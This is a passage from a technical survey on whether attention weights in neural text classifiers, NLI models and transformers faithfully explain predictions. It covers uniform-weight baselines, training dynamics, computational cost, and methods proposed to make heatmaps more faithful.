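*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2018) includes an example that pairs one premise with three hypotheses. The premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. The first hypothesis, that at least three people are on the dock, follows from the premise. The second, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, may or may not be true. The third, that she isn't taking money for them, contradicts the premise. With uniform weights, the model must give the same answer to all three, so it can be right about only one.

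The model's score on SNLI fell from 75.7% to 33.9% when it was trained with uniform weights. Always choosing the most common label scores 34%, according to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020). Any model of this design would therefore fall to chance with uniform weights, however good or bad its attention weights were as explanations.

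Independent evidence suggests that the hypothesis no longer reached the classifier. The people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses left clues to the correct label in the wording, such as "not" in contradictions, and Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that got 67.0% right from the hypothesis alone. A fine-tuned BERT classifier reached 72% in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). A model with any access to the hypothesis should have learned some of these clues and stayed well above 34%.

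Vashishth and colleagues also tested a version of Rocktäschel and colleagues' model, which likewise fell to 33.9%. The original classifier also received the second sentence directly, so it could have used the clues even with uniform attention. The tested version evidently lacked this direct input.

The weights in these models are certainly decisive, but they can still be hard to interpret. Only the scoring function receives both sentences, so it has to compare them, and the classifier has to infer the result from a mix of premise words. Training could therefore produce a scoring function that picks premise positions because they signal a label to the classifier, even if the words there have little to do with the hypothesis. A heatmap would then show a code that the scoring function uses to pass the label to the classifier.

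### Giving both texts a route to the classifier

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, trained an LSTM model with a different design on SNLI. It computes attention over each sentence separately and passes both weighted sums, their difference and their product to the classifier. Neely and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which processes the two sentences as one joined text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with uniform and with learned weights, averaged over three training runs.

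| Dataset | LSTM, uniform | LSTM, learned | DistilBERT, uniform | DistilBERT, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 80.4 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI (like SNLI, more varied texts) | 65.9 | 66.7 | 59.9 | 77.9 |
| Quora (are two questions duplicates?) | 82.9 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 88.8 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87.4 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 82.3 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 84.2 |

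Uniform attention lowered the SNLI score by 0.3 points in the LSTM, compared with 41.8 in Vashishth and colleagues' model. The task and data are the same, and the model with two routes is more accurate. Having two texts therefore doesn't by itself make attention weights important.

This comparison changes two things at once, because Neely and colleagues' LSTM also has no query. Their follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), specifies that the weight on each word depends only on that word's own hidden state. A defender of the gating argument could reply that the model hardly needs this attention because it is single-text attention used twice. That reply is fair, but it replaces the claim about tasks with one about how a model computes its scores.

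Rocktäschel and colleagues' original model helps to separate the two changes because it had both a query and a direct route for the second sentence. Attention raised its accuracy by 2.6 points. The comparison is only approximate, because their model without attention was not the same network with uniform attention. It still suggests that attention with a query improves accuracy on this task by a few points when the second sentence can also bypass attention.

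Translation gives the task-based view better support. The decoder's state serves as the query but also helps determine the next word directly, so it still influences the output when the weights are uniform, and the decoder still receives an average of the source sentence. With uniform weights in both training and use, the model's BLEU score fell from 31.3 to 20.9 on Multi30k and from 12.6 to 3.9 on a harder set of news commentary. These losses reflect a need to draw on different source words at different moments, whereas the SNLI loss is built into the design. Pruthi and colleagues' translation model also lost about six points with uniform attention.

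Bastings and Filippova accepted that findings from text classification may not apply to tasks in which attention is crucial. Bibal and colleagues went further in their survey, reporting that attention "appears to be an explanation" in two-text and translation tasks. That claim is at least arguable for translation, but the SNLI result is not enough to support it for two-text tasks.

### Transformers

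Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights in BERT, adding one layer at a time, and measured accuracy at each step. Accuracy fell substantially on the single-text task too. They explained that the reduction to a gate doesn't apply to a transformer, because each weight depends on a comparison between two positions. That may be right, but it means that their results depend on the model as well as the task, since classifying a film review is a single-text task for both an LSTM and BERT.

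The BERT result is also hard to interpret as evidence about particular weights. Shuffling the attention weights in one layer changes the input to all later layers, so the damage accumulates, and later layers receive vectors unlike any they processed in training. In a transformer trained to translate, shuffling did the most harm in the decoder's first layer and in the attention that connects the decoder to the encoder. Vashishth and colleagues thought this nearly stopped the flow of information from the source sentence. That would show that the model needs the information, but not that the largest weights identify the reasons for a given output word.

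Neely and colleagues' figures for DistilBERT are more useful here, because the model could adapt to uniform attention during fine-tuning. It lost 1.1 points on IMDB and 1.9 on single sentences, but 5.6 on Quora, 10.1 on SNLI and 18.0 on MultiNLI. This is probably the best evidence for a difference between tasks. A transformer needs attention to match particular words in one sentence with particular words in the other. A plain average over all positions can't do that, though it does preserve much of the evidence in a review.

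### Do the weights track importance better with two texts?

A model can depend on attention without giving the highest weights to the most important words. Vashishth and colleagues therefore compared the effects of removing the highest-weighted position and removing a random one, as Serrano and Smith had done. In single-text tasks, the two effects differed little, even when one weight was much larger than the other. In two-text and translation tasks, they differed substantially, and the researchers concluded that attention weights correlate with importance in those tasks.

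Jain and Wallace had already tested two-text tasks with models wired the same way and found no such advantage. The average τ between attention weights and gradients was about as high on SNLI as on most single-text datasets, but it was lower on the CNN questions and the artificial stories, ranging from 0.17 to 0.30. The two results are compatible because τ compares every pair of words, while the removal test concerns only the word with the largest weight. But the removal test has the same weakness as the uniform baseline. When the second text can act only through the weights, removing the largest weight also removes much of the information about that text that reaches the classifier.

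Neely and colleagues compared attention in their LSTM with five other importance measures. On tasks with two texts, the average τ was 0.27 for SNLI, 0.24 for MultiNLI and 0.05 for Quora. On tasks with one text, it was 0.22 for IMDB and 0.13 for single sentences. The two-text tasks had both the highest and the lowest averages. The other measures also agreed less with each other when there were two texts. Neely and colleagues asked which of two words is more important when the contradiction lies between them, a question that no method of ranking single words can answer well.

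### What annotators thought of the heatmaps

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge the weights on IMDB reviews and on the artificial stories with questions. For each task, annotators saw 100 examples with the learned weights and 100 with shuffled weights, in mixed order. They decided whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. Agreement between annotators was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for reviews and 0.82 for stories, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

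| | Reviews, learned | Reviews, shuffled | Stories, learned | Stories, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction correct (%) | 91 | 84 | 98 | 24 |
| Top words judged relevant (%) | 84 | 12 | 98.5 | 22 |

Annotators found most heatmaps of the learned weights sensible in both tasks. After the weights were shuffled, the review classifier was usually still right when its top words were meaningless, while the story model usually failed. The researchers inferred that attention reflects the reasoning behind the answer for stories but not for reviews.

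The texts themselves could produce much of this difference. One review calls the film terrible, the acting lame and the writing bad, so moving weight from one complaint to another leaves plenty of evidence for a negative rating. In the simplest stories, a single sentence contains the answer, and a model that loses that sentence has little other evidence. Jain and Wallace's diabetes task, the exception among their results, also depended on a small part of the input, although it used only one text.

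Vashishth and colleagues interpreted another example as a sign of gating. In a review that begins "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available", the words "great", "too" and "bad" received the most weight. These include words for both sentiments, so readers can't tell from the heatmap alone which one the model chose. But this limit applies to every task, because attention weights are never negative and so can't show whether a word counts for or against an answer. In two-text models too, that information is in the hidden states and the classifier.

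Like the physician's ratings of snippets, the annotators' answers measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Even by that standard, the good result for stories, which are artificial and use a vocabulary of about 40 words, doesn't extend to all two-text tasks. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) compared the attention weights between two recurrent encoders with human annotations of SNLI sentence pairs, and found that the weights were only loosely related to a plausible explanation.

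## Does training put weight on informative words, and does attention speed learning?

In "film truly dreadful", most of the attention weight falls on a word that provides little evidence. If training corrects such mismatches, heatmaps from trained models should be better guides than this example implies. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results suggested that it does, since an LSTM's attention weights helped a simpler classifier. Other researchers have tracked the weights during training to find out why, and their work also bears on the claim that attention helps models learn faster or compute less.

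### How gradient descent changes one score

Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly changing its parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. In the film-review classifier, let eⱼ = θ · hⱼ be the evidence at position j and z = Σᵢ αᵢeᵢ the total evidence. With y = 1 for a positive review and y = −1 for a negative one, the usual loss is

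L = −log σ(yz)

Raising the score sⱼ raises the weight αⱼ and lowers all the others. The derivative of αⱼ with respect to sⱼ is αⱼ(1 − αⱼ), and that of any other weight αᵢ is −αᵢαⱼ. Multiplying each derivative by the evidence at its position and adding them up gives

∂z/∂sⱼ = αⱼeⱼ − αⱼ Σᵢ αᵢeᵢ = αⱼ(eⱼ − z)

The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss:

∂L/∂sⱼ = −y (1 − σ(yz)) αⱼ (eⱼ − z)

The weights sum to one, so z is also the weighted average of the evidence. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so a score rises if the evidence at its position favours the right answer more than the average does, and falls if it does so less. The factor 1 − σ(yz) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer.

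The table shows one training step for the film example, assuming the three scores can change independently. The right answer is "negative" and the step size is 1.

| Word | Weight | Evidence minus average | Change in score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.09 | 1.20 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| truly | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| dreadful | 0.24 | −2.90 | +0.18 | 0.31 |

The step moves weight from "truly" to "dreadful" and lowers the probability of a positive review from 25% to 21%, so training does tend to correct this kind of mismatch. By the same formula, though, the score of a position with almost no weight barely changes, however strong its evidence, and no score changes if the evidence is the same at every position. The changes also shrink towards zero once the model is confident and right, even if the weights are still misplaced. In a real model, the scores also can't change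 independently, because one scoring function computes them for every text.

Training also changes the evidence. The derivative of the loss with respect to eⱼ is −y(1 − σ(yz))αⱼ, so evidence grows fastest where the weight is already high, and stronger evidence then attracts more weight.

### Words tied to a label

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, extended this analysis from one text to a whole training set. They mainly studied a classifier without an encoder, in which each word has the same vector h, and therefore the same two scores, wherever it occurs. The attention score is h · V / λ, where V is a learned query and λ is a scaling factor chosen before training. The polarity score, which this account has called evidence, is h · W, where W holds the classifier's parameters.

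They assumed that every word is positive, negative or neutral, that positive words occur only in positive texts and negative words only in negative ones, and that the two classes mirror each other. Under these assumptions, near the end of training, the polarity scores of positive words should rise and those of negative words should fall. The change in a word's attention score includes a term that sums the expression derived above over all the word's occurrences. This term is positive for both positive and negative words and close to zero for neutral ones, so words tied to either label should gain attention.

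Another term pushes positive and negative words in opposite directions, and its relative size grows with λ. If λ is too large, words tied to one label can get lower attention scores than neutral words. If λ is too small, the analysis of the polarity scores no longer holds.

Sun and Lu tested this on film reviews and newsgroup posts. They counted a word as positive if it occurred more than five times in positive texts and at least three times as often in positive texts as in negative texts. With λ = 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral words, as predicted. With λ = 100, positive words scored below neutral words on single sentences from film reviews. The table shows how accuracy (in percent) changed with λ.

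| λ | Single sentences, no encoder | IMDB, no encoder | IMDB, LSTM encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 88.2 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 88.4 |

At λ = 10,000 the weights are nearly uniform, yet the IMDB model without an encoder was as accurate as at λ = 10. The model had learned polarity scores good enough for a plain average to work. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that training has put the weight on informative words. A very small λ exaggerates differences between scores, which tends to put nearly all the weight on one position. The LSTM model still reached 87.7% in that case, probably because its encoder had combined evidence from the whole review at that position.

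A heatmap can mislead even when attention scores behave as predicted, because it shows each word's weight relative to the rest of the text. In the test sentence "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores. "Progress" got the largest weight because its score was the least negative, although Sun and Lu classed it as neutral.

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) supports the main finding in one-layer attention models trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews. The dot product of a word's embedding with the output vector tracked how much more often the word occurs in positive reviews than in negative ones. Its dot product with the embedding of the classification marker, a special token that collects information from the text, tracked the absolute value of that difference.

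### A proof for sentences with one telling word

Sun and Lu described only tendencies, but *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models* (Lu, Mao and Nayak, 2020) proves where training ends up for a simpler task. Each sentence contains one topic word, which determines the correct answer, and m other words drawn at random from a large dictionary. Every word has its own embedding and its own key, and there is no encoder. The scores start near zero, so the model begins by roughly averaging the word embeddings.

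Any one topic word occurs far more often than any one of the others, so Lu and colleagues treated the other words' scores and embeddings as constant. They then found a fixed relation between a topic word's score s and the length of its embedding v, rescaled by the length of the query:

‖v‖ = √(2(s + (exp(s) − 1)/m))

The two quantities can only grow together. In a sentence with 20 other words, a topic word starts with about 5% of the attention weight. By the time its score is 3, it has half the weight and its rescaled embedding has a length of 2.8. This relation holds for any classifier. Lu and colleagues proved that if the classifier is linear and stays fixed during training, with one independent direction for each topic, the model comes to attend to the topic word in every sentence and its loss approaches zero.

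They had no proof for classifiers that learn, but their experiments suggest that much the same happens. With four topics, 20 other words per sentence and 800 training sentences, models with a fixed classifier, a trainable one and a two-layer one all classified every test sentence correctly. The scores of topic words were about a hundred times as large as those of other words. Attention was weaker in models with more flexible classifiers, because those classifiers could learn more of the task themselves.

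Real reviews have no single topic word, and their attention weights changed during training. "Best" occurred in 128 training samples, 103 of them positive, while "powerful" occurred in only 36, all of them positive. The attention score of "best" rose early because the word appeared more often, but it later fell and "powerful" overtook it. Across the data, the models first attended to common words loosely tied to a label and then to rarer words closely tied to one. Two developers who stop training at different times could therefore get different heatmaps for the same review, and the heatmap from the longer training run would better show which words predict the label.

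### Word associations come first

At the start of training, no position holds useful evidence, so the gradient gives the attention scores no useful direction. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) argued that the model first learns which input words go with which outputs (words in translation, labels in classification) because they occur together, and that only then do these associations move weight to the informative words.

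They tested this with LSTM models by computing the probability the classifier would assign to the right answer if one position had all the attention weight. They ranked positions by this probability and checked whether the position with the highest attention weight was in the top 5%. The ranking came either from the ordinary model or from a second model whose attention weights they had frozen at uniform throughout training. The attention weights they checked always came from the ordinary model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the position with the highest attention weight was in the top 5%.

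| Task | Model with frozen uniform weights | Ordinary model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 53 | 60 | 5 |
| AG News topics | 39 | 48 | 6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65 | 63 | 5 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 20 | 25 | 8 |
| Multi30k translation | 31 | 49 | 7 |
| IWSLT translation | 36 | 55 | 7 |

The model with frozen weights had never learned attention, but its word associations predicted far better than chance where an ordinary model would put its weight. This is good evidence that the associations don't depend on attention. The table also shows that the tendency has limits, since in four out of ten IMDB reviews the most heavily weighted position was outside the top 5% when ranked by the model's own evidence.

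To test the other half of the claim, Snell and colleagues trained models to copy rearrangements of the same 40 words. Every input and output contained all 40 words, so the models could learn nothing from which words occurred together. Some of the 20 training runs failed, but every run succeeded when the researchers drew each input's 40 words from a set of 60. A model with eight heads also learned the original task, provided at least one head had favourable starting values.

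The account rests on two assumptions, and Snell and colleagues gave a counterexample to each. The first is that evidence about a word stays at that word's position. This was roughly true early in training on a toy task where a sequence counts as positive if it contains a certain word, but after long training with uniform weights, the last position held more of the evidence than the word's own position. The second is that attention can put weight wherever the evidence is. However, a model that learned to copy within 300 steps never learned to output the same words in a fixed scrambled order, although the word associations were identical. Snell and colleagues defended the account as a useful approximation and reported that it had predicted the copying failures when one of them expected the task to be easy.

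Together, these studies explain why ordinary training often puts weight on informative words. But "informative" here means that a word is associated with a label across the training data. None of the proofs covers models with an encoder, which can move evidence from one word's position to another.

### Does attention reduce the number of training steps?

The feedback between weight and evidence is the main reason to expect attention to speed up learning. Lu and colleagues tested this on their artificial task by comparing a full model with one that had frozen scores and one that had frozen embeddings. All three reached 100% accuracy on test sentences, but the loss fell fastest in the full model, which converged after about 1,000 passes through the data.

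The feedback can also work in reverse and slow learning at first, even on a task made for attention. If a topic word's embedding starts out pointing the wrong way, its evidence is worse than average, so its score falls. The lower weight then slows the correction of the embedding. In one such run, the topic word's embedding began to grow faster than in the model with frozen scores only at about pass 370.

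In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) found that attention is the slower part to learn. Their basic task was to detect whether a string contains one particular symbol out of 50. They used a transformer with one attention layer and one head, and trained its attention weights and output layer either together or in separate phases.

| Order of training | Test accuracy |
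|---|---|
| Both together | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 |
| Output layer only | 0.86 |
| One attention step, then the output layer | 0.76 |
| One output step, one attention step, then the output layer | 1.00 |

When both parts trained together, the output layer began to single out the target symbol before the attention weights did. The weights started to move noticeably at about step 31 and had nearly settled by step 127. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that a single attention step from uniform weights, followed by any amount of training of the output layer, fails for at least one target symbol. The gradient formula explains this, because the scores get no useful signal until the evidence at the target differs from the rest in the right direction.

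They tried five other tasks and found the same order of learning, though on one task the attention soon caught up. The three-phase plan matched joint training on all but one of these tasks, which was to decide whether a string contained both of two symbols. The model for that task had four attention heads, some of which may have favoured a target symbol from the start. The experiments show that attention was necessary for full accuracy on the basic task, but they do not show that it made learning faster.

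Speed also depends on the kind of attention. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, compared soft attention, which averages all positions, with hard attention, which picks one. In their main task, the model sees a set of small images, only one of which shows a car, a plane or a bird, and has to name which of the three is present. They fixed the weight on the relevant image at various levels and measured how much a slightly higher weight would reduce the loss. With soft attention, the reduction was large at low weights and shrank as the weight rose, while with hard attention it started small and grew.

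The reason is that a soft-attention classifier can learn to recognise a car in a blend of images, so its loss can approach zero while much of the weight is still on irrelevant ones. A hard-attention classifier sometimes receives only an irrelevant image, so its loss stays above zero until nearly all the weight is on the relevant one. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore trained a hybrid with soft attention first and then hard attention. The table shows the percentage of inputs each model classified correctly after equal computing time and, in brackets, the percentage it classified correctly with most of the weight on the relevant part.

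| Task | Soft | Hard | Soft, then hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of 5 images | 75.3 (37.1) | 63.3 (37.8) | 76.6 (59.0) |
| Sets of 20 images | 65.2 (23.8) | 42.1 (1.9) | 66.0 (38.2) |
| Hate speech, plain embeddings | 51.6 (4.6) | 54.3 (2.7) | 54.6 (21.6) |
| Hate speech, self-attention encoder | 49.6 (9.2) | 49.8 (23.4) | 49.0 (24.6) |

Soft attention learned much more within the same time on images, but not on the hate-speech posts, the only text in the table. For these posts, the "right part" is the words that annotators marked as reasons for the label. The low figure shows that ordinary soft attention rarely concentrated on those words, but it doesn't prove that the weights are uninformative, because other words may also be good evidence for the label. Every model in the comparison used attention, so the results cannot show whether attention is better than no attention.

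Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simplified model in which training adjusts a set of value vectors and their scores. As in the derivation above, each score changes according to how far its position differs from the weighted average. They proved that, with the loss used in classification, the weights eventually converge on a single position, even when equal weights would work just as well. This is compatible with the finding that soft attention stalls, because the effect grows only with the logarithm of training time, and an ordinary run can stop long before the weights converge. With a squared-error loss, the weights concentrate only in part.

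This matters for heatmaps because the position that ends up with the most weight is the one that happened to have a small lead at the start. In one experiment by Varre and colleagues, every word in a text was enough to reveal the right label. A one-layer, one-head transformer still concentrated its attention on a few words, and changing a single word could often reverse its answer. The effect faded with more heads and layers. A dark patch in a heatmap may therefore mark just one of many equally informative words. Varre and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models and found much more concentrated weights in the one with softmax than in the one with separate sigmoid gates. Their proof assumes that the gradient always points along the target direction, which real training doesn't guarantee, and it doesn't address whether concentration speeds learning.

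Other theoretical results show that attention can be learned quickly under special conditions. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) proves that two gradient steps can be enough to align a model's query with the signal it must find, and that the alignment improves with more data. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, by Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, proves fast convergence on linear regression, but with a variant of gradient descent designed for the purpose.

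There is little evidence that attention reduces the number of training steps on real text. The best direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues' artificial task, in which one word determines each answer. RETAIN, the heart-failure model, was slower to train than an ordinary recurrent network, but its design also differed in other ways. A fair test would train the same text model with learned and with uniform weights and count the steps each takes to reach the same accuracy. Learned weights are unlikely to speed up training much for many classifiers, because those classifiers are almost as accurate with uniform weights.

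### Does attention reduce computation per input?

Ordinary soft attention processes every word, although people sometimes suppose that it saves work by letting a model skip unimportant ones. The model has to compute a hidden state and a score for each position before it can calculate the weights, and multiplying a vector by 0.001 takes as long as multiplying it by 0.9. In a transformer, attention adds a great deal of computation, because each head compares every position with every other.

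To save computation, a model has to skip some positions entirely. Xue, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Not All Attention Is Needed*, built a Gated Attention Network that does this. A small auxiliary LSTM first processes the text and gives each position's gate a probability of being open. The model then samples each gate as 0 (closed) or 1 (open) and computes attention weights only where the gate is open. An on-off gate has no useful gradient, so during training they replaced it with a smooth approximation. They also added a penalty on open gates, much as Raiman had done in *Occam's Gates*.

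The table compares its accuracy with that of the same two-layer LSTM without attention and with ordinary soft attention. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | No attention | Soft attention | Gated Attention Network | Positions left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.1 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 20 |
| AG News topics | 91.4 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 43 |
| Film-review sentences, five ratings | 41.3 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 47 |
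| Film-review sentences, two ratings | 80.4 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 60 |
| Types of question | 88.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 44 |

The network matched or slightly beat soft attention while attending to between a fifth and three fifths of the positions. This is good evidence that a classifier doesn't need to attend to every position. But the main LSTM still processes the whole text, so the model may use a word even when its gate is closed.

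Xue and colleagues also reported that the network cut the arithmetic for attention on IMDB from 2.4 billion operations to 0.4 billion, but this leaves out both LSTMs. The figures appear to be totals for the 25,000 test reviews, which average 231 words, so soft attention takes only about 400 operations per word. By a rough count, an auxiliary LSTM of the size they used needs more than 100,000 operations per word, and even the smallest one they tried would need over 10,000. The complete network therefore almost certainly does more arithmetic than the model it is meant to improve on.

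The balance could be different in a transformer, where attention takes a larger share of the computation on long texts. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (2025) measures how quickly attention over a limited number of tokens approaches its result over very many. On long texts processed by BERT and by BigBird, a transformer designed to skip most comparisons, the error shrank more slowly than the inverse square root of the number of tokens, so quadrupling the tokens cut it by less than half. In a classification test, sparse attention also approached the results of full attention slowly. A model that leaves out many positions may therefore need to restore a large share of them to recover the last of its accuracy. To show that leaving out positions saves computation, researchers would have to count all the operations in the model, including those that choose the positions, and compare models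 of equal accuracy.

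## Does the weight on a position measure the contribution of its word?

Training tends to put attention weight on the positions that hold the evidence, but a heatmap displays that weight on the words at those positions. The shading measures each word's contribution only if the hidden state at each position mainly represents its own word, the vectors that the weights multiply are similar in size, and no other layer mixes the positions. Many models meet none of these conditions.

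### When every position carries the same evidence

A recurrent encoder passes information along the text, so in a review that contains "dreadful", the hidden state for "film" can hold strong evidence for a negative rating. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word* that ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Training rewards the right label, and a model can find it without keeping any information about "film" at the position of "film".

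In the extreme case, the evidence θ · hᵢ has the same value e at every position. The weights sum to one, so

θ · c = Σᵢ αᵢ(θ · hᵢ) = e Σᵢ αᵢ = e

If the evidence is the same at every position, any choice of attention weights gives the same output. If the evidence varies a little, the output is still a weighted average of it, so it lies between the lowest and highest values. For example, if the evidence in a review ranges from −4.8 to −4.4, the probability of a positive review stays between 0.8% and 1.2% whatever the weights are.

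Tutek and Šnajder checked how close real models come to this case. For each position, they calculated the probability the model would give its predicted class if that position had all the weight. In a task with two classes, a position with no evidence would give 0.5. In one film-review sentence they plotted, most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. Across all positions, the probability averaged 0.71 for film-review sentences and 0.89 for news stories.

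### Training hidden states to keep their own words

Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways to make each hidden state preserve its word. One of them, which they call tying, adds a penalty for the distance between a hidden state hₜ and the embedding eₜ of the word at the same position:

(δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method hides 15% of the words during training and makes the encoder predict both the hidden words and the label.

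The table compares ordinary and tied models, all with a one-layer LSTM and additive attention. F1 is out of 100, and the loss is how many points F1 falls when a model's trained attention weights are shuffled. The last two columns give the average probability from single positions.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss, ordinary | Loss, tied | Single positions, ordinary | Single positions, tied |
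|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| IMDB film reviews | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Tying lowered F1 by about one point at most. It made every model depend more on where its weight was, modestly for anemia and much more for the others. Predicting masked words also made the models more sensitive to shuffling. Joining each word's embedding to its hidden state had little effect except on 20 Newsgroups, probably because the classifier could still rely on the recurrent half of the vector.

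As the film example showed, a model can be sensitive to shuffling even though its heatmap highlights the wrong word. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledged that they had no direct test of whether the weights rank the words correctly. They also defined the relevant words as those a human reader would pick, so their standard is what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

The repair may not carry over to deeper encoders. In a preliminary experiment with three-layer LSTMs, the ordinary models lost no more than 1.4 points when their weights were shuffled, so mixing seems to increase with depth. Tying still helped, but on IMDB the loss from shuffling was only half as large as with one layer.

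Mohankumar and colleagues penalized models for producing hidden states that resemble each other. They also built an LSTM that subtracts from each new hidden state whatever it shares with the average of the earlier ones.

On Yelp reviews, ordinary models gave 28.6% of their attention to punctuation, which made up 11.0% of the text. With the penalty on similarity between hidden states, the share fell to 3.1%. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a program to select a short set of words from which the model could predict the label almost as accurately as from the full text. On IMDB, the ordinary model gave these words 47% of its attention, and the model trained with the penalty gave them 76%.

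The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose by about 65% on average across their datasets. On Quora, where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates, it rose from 0.19 to 0.58. But it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI, and accuracy on the CNN questions fell from 63.1% to 58.2%. Annotators who saw heatmaps from both models preferred the new ones in 72% of Yelp reviews, 62% of SNLI pairs and 99% of the simplest artificial stories. Those preferences measure plausibility, but the other results suggest that the weights also became more faithful.

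### Scaling each word by a learned score

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder as it was and added a number for each word in the vocabulary. The number s(x) belongs to the word x and doesn't depend on context. The model multiplies it into the weighted sum:

c = Σᵢ αᵢ s(xᵢ) hᵢ

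They tested this on five datasets with five kinds of encoder, including BERT. To test whether a ranking of words was faithful, they deleted words from the text itself, starting with the highest-ranked, until the decision changed. The table gives averages for additive attention, with s computed in the simplest of their three ways. "Gradient" means the derivative of the output with respect to the attention weight, as in Serrano and Smith's tests.

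| Ranking of words | Decisions changed by deleting the top word, ordinary | Same, with scaling | Words deleted before the decision changed, ordinary | Same, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 44% | 39% |
| Weight times gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32% | 17% |

The large gains are all in the second row, where the number of words to delete in the discharge summaries fell from about 220 to 44. The plain attention weight improved only slightly on one test and got worse on the other. This is because a word's contribution to the classifier's score is now αᵢ s(xᵢ)(θ · hᵢ), so the heatmap leaves out two factors instead of one. The derivative with respect to αᵢ is s(xᵢ)(θ · hᵢ), which includes both. Scaling therefore makes it easier to compute a good explanation from the model, but it helps very little if someone looks only at the weights.

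The same experiments give further evidence that mixing is part of the problem. In the unscaled models, deleting the word with the highest weight changed 4.8% of decisions with BERT, 6.2% with recurrent encoders, 8.0% with a network that processes each word separately, and 9.3% with a convolutional network. Jain and Wallace had found a similar contrast between encoders.

### Sparser weights

Softmax gives every position some weight, so its heatmaps have a little shading everywhere and are hard to read. Some researchers therefore replaced softmax with functions such as sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, hoping that the model would then visibly rely on a few words. Meister and colleagues tested this idea on three classification tasks in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) and found no support for it.

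Sparse attention selects a few hidden states, but each of them can depend on many words. Meister and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread over the input, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have the same influence). For recurrent models of IMDB reviews, the figure was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. As they made the weights sparser, the correlation between attention weights and the importance of input words fell.

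Meister and colleagues suspect that a model attending to only a few positions learns to pack information from the whole text into them. Pruthi and colleagues' models had moved gender information between positions in a similar way. The evidence is preliminary, and Meister and colleagues cite another study in which sparse attention helped with a different method of extracting explanations. But a cleaner heatmap is not necessarily more faithful.

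### The length of the weighted vector

Even if each vector represented only its own word, a large weight on a short vector would add little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, took this into account for transformers. An attention head multiplies the value at each position by the weight, and then multiplies the result by an output matrix. These steps can be regrouped so that the head's output at position i is

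yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the vector that enters the layer at position j, and f(xⱼ) is that vector after the value and output matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed to measure a position's contribution by the length ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ instead of by αᵢⱼ alone.

They applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had found that the marker separating two passages attracts very large weights, but by this measure it contributed little. The rank correlation between the weight on the marker and the length of its vector was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero for ordinary words. This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that a head puts its weight on the marker when its function does not apply to the text.

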